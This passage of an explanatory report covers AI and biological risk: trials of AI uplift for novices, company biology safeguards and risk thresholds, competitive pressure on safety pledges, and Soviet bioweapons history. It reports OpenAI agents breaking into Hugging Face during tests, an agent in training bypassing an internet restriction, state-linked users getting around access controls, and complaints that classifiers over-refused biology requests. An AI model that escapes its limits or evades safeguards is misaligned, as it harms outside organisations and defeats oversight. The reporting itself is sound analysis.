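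The medical aim is to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Bacteria can also evolve resistance to phages, so the team tried a mixture of its new phages on *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture cleared the resistant strains, but a comparable mixture of natural phages did not. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the tests were done in laboratory dishes, so the phages are still far from being a treatment. Improving one trait of a phage can also weaken another, and longer genomes would require researchers to build and test far more designs.

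The general approach is not inherently limited to phages, which is why the developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in the laboratory that it worked.

### Novices in the laboratory

Early studies found little uplift. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 at most slightly improved the accuracy of answers about biological threats, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

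By early 2025 the models had improved a great deal. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

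Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that participants had to work out for themselves which procedures to follow and which equipment they needed. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

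The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily have been due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

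They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, which they had not planned to do, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. The best evidence of a benefit came from partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

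Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial was easier than the real task in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. It was harder in others, because participants could work only during the sessions and had just four hours of training in how to use a language model.

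### What the transcripts showed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that the novices in the trial knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. The researchers, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Before starting any practical work on the task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which someone can do entirely on a computer.

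The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 77 had tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded in the practical part. Using the original count of 56, the success rate would have been 21 percent.

The AI models had often given bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and the researchers suggest that a new trial could find more uplift.

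The 41 percent may overstate the novices' skill, since those who chose a workable approach may also have been better with their hands. DNA assembly was also only one of the three core tasks, so better advice on it might not have helped many more people finish all three. Still, a better model can fix failures caused by bad advice, so those failures should not count as evidence that the need for manual skill will keep protecting us.

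### Novices at the computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices' tasks involved no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, using AI for some tasks but not others. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

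| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices, in groups of 10 and 47 |
| AI models | Mid-2025 | Mostly mid-2025 |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated effect (95% interval) | 1.42 times the chance of success on a typical task (0.74–2.62) | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63–6.87) |

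The two estimates in the last row are not directly comparable. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a fourfold increase in the odds does not mean accuracy rose fourfold. Accuracy in the computer-based study rose a little more than threefold, which is still a large effect, and the interval makes chance an unlikely explanation.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not show that the novices had become better virologists. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that many participants did not know how to use them well. About nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

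On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, which may have left AI with less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this exception is hard to interpret.

### Newer models

Both studies measured the effect of models that are now more than a year old. The Hindustan Times article reports that later models, working alone, scored 55 to 61 percent on the same virology test, about as well as teams of leading human virologists. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The agents work alone on these tasks, so a high score would not show how much they help a beginner in the lab.

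Machines can also take over some of the hands-on laboratory work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 experiments and the robots carried them out, cutting the cost of making a test protein from a previous best of $698 a gram to $422. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. The work depended on a large automated facility that few people could use without the owner's knowledge.

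AI still helps most scientists less in the laboratory than in other parts of their work. Hall reports this in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, citing a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this even among researchers who used AI a lot.

### Three views of the risk

Some people expect grave risk soon. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* compares biology with computer security, where Anthropic's model Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in critical software before governments had prepared. Scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several biology tests, have risen with successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower because they refuse risky questions, but frontier models keep improving on the questions they do answer. The War on the Rocks article describes a more extreme version, in which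 an AI smarter than any person invents a virus that destroys civilisation.

The rise in scores is real, and several companies strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices dangerous help. The comparison with computer security is weaker. A model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, whereas SecureBio accepts that biological harm requires physical work. The index measures performance on computer-based tests, and in 2025 large gains on such tests came with little or no gain in completed laboratory work. The phage results don't support the prospect of a civilisation-ending virus, since the designs that worked were close relatives of a known virus.

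At the other extreme, some biologists think AI will add little to what the best experts can do. The War on the Rocks article attributes this view to Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who have experience designing synthetic viruses. According to the article, which is critical of their view, they believe that virus design is extremely hard and that production would require more expertise than even a hostile state could easily gather. The virologist Michael Imperiale makes a related point in the Hindustan Times article, that producing a working virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. Much of the skill of working out why an experiment failed is tacit.

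The laboratory trial is weaker support for this view than it first seems. It was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and according to its transcripts, many failures came from bad advice. Looking only at the best experts also misses much of the risk. If AI lets moderately skilled people do what only leading specialists could do before, more people have that ability, even if the specialists themselves gain nothing.

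The War on the Rocks article takes a position in between. It argues that AI design tools already help moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from scratch, and someone with training still has to make the virus. If so, the main danger would resemble familiar ones, such as natural pandemics and older kinds of weapons programme, and defences against known viruses would remain the most important protection.

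This middle view fits the evidence best, although it is still partly inference. The company that redesigned a viral coat for gene therapy had professional staff and months of time, and it was not trying to make anything harmful. Nobody has shown that a less skilled group could use the same tools to make a virus more dangerous. The claim that manufacture stays hard also needs qualifying, because the author estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the necessary laboratory skills and expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s.

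Most of the uncertainty concerns people who are neither novices nor leading experts. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. A state programme might gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more because it already has specialists and equipment. Hong and colleagues enrolled only novices, so their estimate of 1.4 does not apply to either group.

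### Paying for both uses at once

In the basic race model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger comes from teams skipping precautions. A developer of dual-use technology can take every precaution in its own laboratory and still add to the danger, because others could misuse the capability it sells. For example, a company might pay for better predictions of how proteins bind in order to develop better medicines, but the same predictions could also help someone cause harm.

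A firm that gives up a capability also gives up the drugs it might have found with it, and a rival may find them instead. The War on the Rocks author expects AI biology tools to deliver cures before they cause harm, and thinks the benefits are too compelling to ignore when deciding whether to hold the technology back. If cures do come first, competitors will see the rewards of going faster well before they see the damage.

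Slowing the development of the largest general-purpose models would not stop this, because many of the tools that matter most for designing proteins and genomes are specialised and cost far less to build. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. University groups also compete to build these tools, and an agreement among a few large AI companies would not cover them.

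Funders can separate medical uses from harmful ones in some projects. The phage researchers, for example, pursued a treatment for bacterial infections without training their models on viruses that infect people. This is much harder with general abilities, such as working out why an experiment failed. Medical laboratories would pay for an assistant that could do that reliably, but the same assistant would have been just as useful to the novices in the 2025 trial.

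## How competition between companies affects their biology models

AI companies already sell assistants meant to do some of this work. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its first frontier model built for a single field. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the model's early partners and describes a plug-in that connects it to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. GPT-Rosalind outperformed OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven biology tasks. It improved most at designing materials for molecular cloning, which includes the kind of DNA assembly that most novices failed at in the 2025 trial. OpenAI offers the model only to vetted organisations, so a beginner can't sign up, but drug companies are now paying for progress on one of the skills that the chatbots in that trial lacked.

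### The drug market

Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which connects to medical databases and laboratory notebook software, in January 2026. It also bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* reports that Anthropic has set up a laboratory near San Francisco and works with the drug companies Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs develops drugs itself and gives outsiders no access to its latest models.

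Customers use Claude partly to save time on paperwork. At the biotechnology company Enveda, it cut the time to check a set of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to under three, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. Customers also use it to improve molecules. BigHat Biosciences used Claude with automated equipment to test about 1,010 variations of two antibody fragments in ten weeks, and the best version of one bound its cancer target more than ten times as tightly as the original. Most of the treatments in these projects are still experimental.

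*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 launch post for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs bound to their targets, across 12 targets. Two outside organisations tested the designs. Anthropic gives 10 to 15 percent as the usual rate today, well below the War on the Rocks article's figure of about half in 2025. Success rates vary with the target and the definition of success, so the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain, but the company clearly considers protein design worth advertising.

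Competition also pushes companies to seek data their rivals lack, since public archives are open to every developer. Isomorphic Labs attributes large gains in its drug-design system to proprietary data and unpublished methods, and the developer Boltz has agreed to train models on private data from Pfizer. Teran expects this to concentrate advanced capabilities in wealthy companies. That could keep some capabilities away from attackers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do.

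Companies also compete for scientific credit. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a possible gene-editing mechanism in viral DNA, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic had not established what the sequences do and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and had used Claude extensively in his research, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. Whoever was first, Anthropic now both supplies biologists and competes with them, and it has a reason to announce results early.

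### Complaints about refusals

A drug company can't use a model that refuses to discuss drugs. Experts interviewed for Teran's survey suggested that safeguards often block harmless work. This happened on a large scale in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, sent anything that looked like biology to a less capable Claude model.

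Users complained about the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes work sessions that stopped halfway through a task and a joke that the model would not explain how babies are made. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms or school biology now usually get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Professional researchers therefore need trusted access to use the company's best model for their work.

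The 85 percent figure doesn't show whether the safeguard became weaker. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests a day, of which 10 were dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. The fall is 85 percent whether those 150 include all 10 dangerous requests or only five. A more accurate classifier can let more harmless requests through without missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally" block harmful and dual-use research questions, but did not publish how often it misses them.

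Anthropic's account of the launch is more informative about competitive pressure than the later loosening is. The company could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier, which it estimates would have taken weeks or months, but it chose to release the model on time and disappoint biologists. For a company that earns money in many fields, a crude block on one of them can cost much less than a delay in all of them. Companies can use this kind of safeguard and still compete because it delays a release very little.

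Blocking biology requests costs a company more as biology brings in more revenue. Anthropic already describes biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and each new drug-company partner gives it another reason to block fewer requests. Some of the demand is not legitimate, though. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attack, but concluded that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls.

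### Company thresholds for biological risk

The largest developers have written policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability as one of three categories of severe risk. Both companies distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
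|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Critical: help for experts in creating a highly dangerous new threat, or the ability to carry out the whole process without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons | CB-2: significant help in making new weapons with catastrophic potential |

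Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combined filters against weapons-related requests with better security against theft of the model. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, and for the first time treated a model as having High capability in biology. Both companies called these steps precautionary, since neither had shown that its model had crossed the relevant capability threshold.

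By spring 2026, the companies' language was firmer. Teran reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rated GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview at equivalent levels, meaning that the models could meaningfully help users with some technical background but could not give expert-level help with novel catastrophic weapons. In June, in the system card (a published record of safety tests) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, a more capable model released in September, with expert attackers, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It again concluded that the model fell short of the next tier, and kept the same safeguards.

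These findings are hard for anyone else to check. Steph Guerra of RAND points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test the danger from end to end, because that would require someone to build a biological weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio adds that even detecting a jump in biological capability usually requires slow, expensive laboratory experiments. A company must therefore rely on partial tests, and it interprets them knowing that finding its model has crossed a threshold would bring further restrictions on a product its rivals may soon match.

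Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A revision can make a vague standard more precise and is not evidence of bad faith, but it means that two "not crossed" findings from different months may have been judged against different standards. Experts in Teran's survey wanted developers and governments to decide first how much risk is tolerable, since otherwise no one can tell from a test result what to do.

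### Promises that depend on rivals

A threshold restrains a company only if crossing it has consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the company could not put the required protections in place in time, it would pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise and added an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes its central condition, that Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A July revision of the policy kept the appendix.

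Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now argues some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies keep them too. On this reasoning, a careful company that stops alone loses its influence over the technology while less careful ones carry on, so the public is little safer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author who takes significant responsibility for the change says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, but accepts that it had let people think it was binding itself to pause.

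Critics reply that the companies helped create the situation they now cite as an excuse. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling regulation. He argues that if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, the same rules would have bound their rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints, including those about the new policy, the company's enormous purchases of computing power and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

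Anthropic's argument and Tegmark's are compatible. A pause by one company may achieve little today partly because companies did not secure common rules earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of the company's sacrifices, including very aggressive biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them.

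The new condition resembles the basic race model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead, so it is weakest in a close race. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 just 15 days apart and placed them at equivalent levels of biological risk. By that measure, neither company had a significant lead in biology, so a promise to delay only with such a lead would not have applied. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from the public, but because of its hacking ability. The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and Anthropic knows little about rivals' unreleased models.

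OpenAI adopted a different condition in April 2025, writing that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Tegmark.

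OpenAI's condition rests on the idea that refusing to give dangerous help achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. This reasoning would be strongest if the rival's model were open-weight, because nobody could recall it. It is weaker when the rival is another company selling access. That company might repair its safeguards the following week, voluntarily or under government order, which would leave OpenAI's lower standard as the remaining danger. Two companies with the same condition could also each treat the other's lapse as a reason to relax their safeguards. The duty to stay more protective than the rival limits this, provided someone can compare their safeguards.

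OpenAI must announce the adjustment if it uses its clause, so outsiders would at least know it had done so. Under Anthropic's clause, outsiders could not tell a decision not to delay from a decision that no delay was needed.

### Shared testing and deliberate slowdowns

Competitors have also cooperated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading developers, supported the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Rivals have good reason to share the expense of such a large trial, because a company that paid for it alone would be giving its competitors useful information for free. The trial also reported combined results for the models, so no company risked being ranked last.

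*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a Frontier Model Forum brief that draws on experts from its member companies, concludes that safeguards built into a single biological design tool are unlikely to be enough when agents can use it. The brief recommends common evaluation methods and more information sharing, but it doesn't require members to do anything. Funding is a stronger sign of commitment. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind will also work with it.

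Companies can cooperate on research with little loss of position in the race. They lose more by slowing down, but two leading companies did so in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the part of training that prepares its models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

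In September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access, and the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals applied, and called for shared standards.

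In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea and accepted that it would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He had already told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

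In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed the development of new models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* describes a six-week delay that would last until January, or longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Teran gives an interval of about six weeks between releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so Anthropic was giving up roughly one release cycle to its competitors. Amodei had asked for coordination two months earlier, but Anthropic slowed down without a binding agreement.

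None of these slowdowns followed a biological incident. OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's in the summer, came after agents had escaped their limits. Amodei denied that the November slowdown was connected to any incident, but he announced it together with tighter security for the places where Anthropic tests its models. An agent that breaks into another company leaves records, and investigators can name the developer within weeks. Misuse of a biology model would be harder to trace. The pauses therefore show that companies will accept a loss after a visible failure of their own, but they are much weaker evidence that companies would stop because of an uncertain warning from a laboratory test.

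OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of its Astra model. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, since it can use at least some of the same machines to serve customers. This may not have been OpenAI's motive, but it makes it harder to see the pause as purely a sacrifice.

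### Which changes competition caused

The best-documented effect of competition is on what companies promise. Both policies name rivals as a reason for relaxing a restraint, so readers need not infer a motive from the timing. The effect on biology safeguards is much less clear. Four months after Anthropic attached conditions to its promise to delay, it launched Fable 5 with a block on biology so broad that it angered its own customers. If the new policy had made the company careless about biology, the block should have been narrower. The policy may instead have affected training decisions, which outsiders cannot see.

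The acquisitions, laboratories and partnerships show that competition for customers has drawn money and people into biology. Competition probably also added to the pressure for fewer refusals, but Anthropic gave its users' frustration as the reason and did not mention rivals. A company with no competitors would also want to reduce that frustration. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to compare how companies change their safeguards when a rival releases a less restricted biology model with how they change them at other times. In their own statements about their biology safeguards, the companies do not describe any changes made when a rival released such a model.

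Other changes merely happened at around the same time. The Decoder noted that OpenAI added its clause about competitors shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A race could explain both, but so could faster testing methods, and neither change shows that OpenAI tested biology less thoroughly. Anthropic rewrote its policy during a dispute with the US Defense Department, which stopped using Claude after the company refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios describes the rewrite and the dispute together, but Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite concern other AI developers.

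The dispute does show how quickly a competitor can step in. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the government's classified networks. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so its refusal may have won it some public support despite losing it the government as a customer. A company that refuses a dangerous biology request is less likely to gain such support, because the public will rarely hear about the refusal.

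Experts disagree about whether the safeguards will last. Teran (2026) interviewed 21 specialists for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, an earlier edition of the survey. Some expected the major companies to voluntarily maintain responsible practices, while others were very pessimistic, citing recent political changes and competition between nations. No law required the biology safeguards of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and there was no common standard for what a model should refuse.

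## How rivalry between states affects biological research

A government could turn the companies' voluntary safeguards into law, but the law would not bind laboratories in a rival country, so officials may fear that strict rules would let the rival get ahead. Governments also pay for biological research, some of it in military laboratories. That research can alarm other states even when it is meant to protect people from disease.

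### Why defensive research looks suspicious

Suppose a state fears that a rival is pulling ahead in biology, so it funds university research, vaccine factories and high-security laboratories for studying dangerous microbes. To develop a vaccine, scientists in those laboratories may have to grow a virus and learn how it evades the immune system. The rival's intelligence service sees the budget, the buildings and some published papers, all of which would also fit a weapons programme. The rival expands its own defensive research as a precaution, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fears.

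Some invented numbers show how little the rival has learned. Suppose it begins by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the state has a secret biological weapons programme. A state with a programme would build such a laboratory 90 percent of the time. A state without one would still build it 60 percent of the time, because it wants vaccines anyway. Once the rival has seen the laboratory, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a chance of

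(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7 percent.

A missile silo would be much stronger evidence. If the rival began with the same 5 percent suspicion that a state had missiles, and a state without missiles would build a silo only 1 percent of the time, seeing one would raise the rival's estimate to 83 percent.

A state's vaccine laboratory should barely change a rival's estimate of whether that state has a weapons programme, but the rival may still act. Even a 7 percent chance of a devastating weapon can justify a lot of spending on vaccines, and the rival's officials would rather explain an unused stockpile than an undetected attack. The first state can do little to reassure them, because a tour of the laboratory would look the same whether or not the state had a weapons programme elsewhere.

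Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), point out that intelligence agencies depend on things they can observe, such as buildings and military exercises, and are likely to miss a small covert programme. AI gives them even less to observe, since a model that predicts immune escape runs on the same computers whatever its users intend. Agencies can also overestimate a threat. During the Second World War the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons, yet Western governments seem not to have known how extensive Japan's programme was. Japan used such weapons against China, and is the only country known to have used them on a large scale.

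Inspections face the same difficulty. The scholar Tristan Volpe, whom Cross and Carus cite, places biotechnology in an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into the civilian economy. Inspectors would have to examine many legitimate laboratories, at great expense, and could still miss a violation.

Fear of a rival has contributed to biological weapons programmes, though its role is easy to overstate. The Allies organised theirs during the Second World War so that they could retaliate if Germany attacked first. But Cross and Carus argue that American officials used poorly sourced reports about Germany to justify a programme that those reports did not drive. Leading scientific advisers already saw biological weapons as a potential new form of warfare.

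### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union built by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme in history, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists article about a 2012 book by the weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The programme began in the 1920s, before the Cold War, but its great expansion came just after the United States officially halted its own programme in 1969.

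At the end of 1971 the Soviet Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such programmes. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, traces part of the problem to the treaty's drafting. The American and Soviet text left out the ban on research and the system of on-site verification that an earlier British draft had included. When the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet programme became illegal, but inspectors had no right to visit it.

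Most of the institutes in the Soviet bioweapons programme looked civilian. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. According to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's task was to manage a secret programme code-named Ferment, which aimed to genetically engineer strains of pathogens that had never existed in nature. Because a pharmaceutical organisation has ordinary reasons to employ geneticists and grow microbes in bulk, Biopreparat's buildings and purchases revealed little about its weapons work.

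The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet American intelligence grossly underestimated it. Its full scale came to light only when senior weapons scientists defected to the West in 1989 and 1992. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed its existence in April 1992. Cross and Carus write that a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called the underestimate the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

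Rivalry does not easily explain the expansion, because Soviet leaders approved it two years after the American programme had ended. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed several of the Soviet programme's former leading scientists. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

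In the late 1960s the US government ran a covert campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". As the Federation of American Scientists summarises their argument, the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped working on biological weapons.

This differs from the usual security dilemma, in which a rival misreads an honest defensive step. The United States sent a deliberately threatening signal and then gave up its weapons, and Soviet officials apparently believed the signal but not the renunciation. A government that has bluffed about its weapons will find it harder to convince a rival that it has given them up.

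Belief in an American programme only partly explains the Soviet one. According to the 2014 testimony, a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences played the main role in keeping the programme going. Cross and Carus likewise attribute the large military programmes to internal politics and bureaucracy as well as to perceived threats. They add that evidence of a Soviet doctrine for using the weapons in battle is so sparse that one may never have existed. Secrecy could also explain the lack of evidence, but if the generals had wanted the weapons to answer a particular American threat, some plan for using them ought to have surfaced in the decades since.

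The historians use cautious wording ("appear to have", "may have led"), which applies most directly to the anthrax weapon. Most likely, suspicion of the United States made the expansion larger and easier to justify, and scientists with an interest in the work kept it going. Both could have happened even if the United States had no biological weapons.

### The American commission on biotechnology

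The United States and China compete in biotechnology mostly over medicine, farming and manufacturing, but American officials increasingly treat this competition as a matter of national security. In 2022 Congress used a defence bill to set up an 11-member commission on emerging biotechnology that includes lawmakers from both parties. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* names Senator Todd Young as chair and notes that the commission consulted stakeholders more than 1,800 times and reviewed classified material.

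The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* in April 2025. PharmaVoice quotes its central claim, that China is "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" after 20 years of treating the field as a strategic priority. The commission gave the United States three years to act and warned that the country might never recover from falling behind. The report's section headings are less stark, describing the United States as falling behind "in key areas" and China as "closing the gap", which implies that the United States still leads in other areas.

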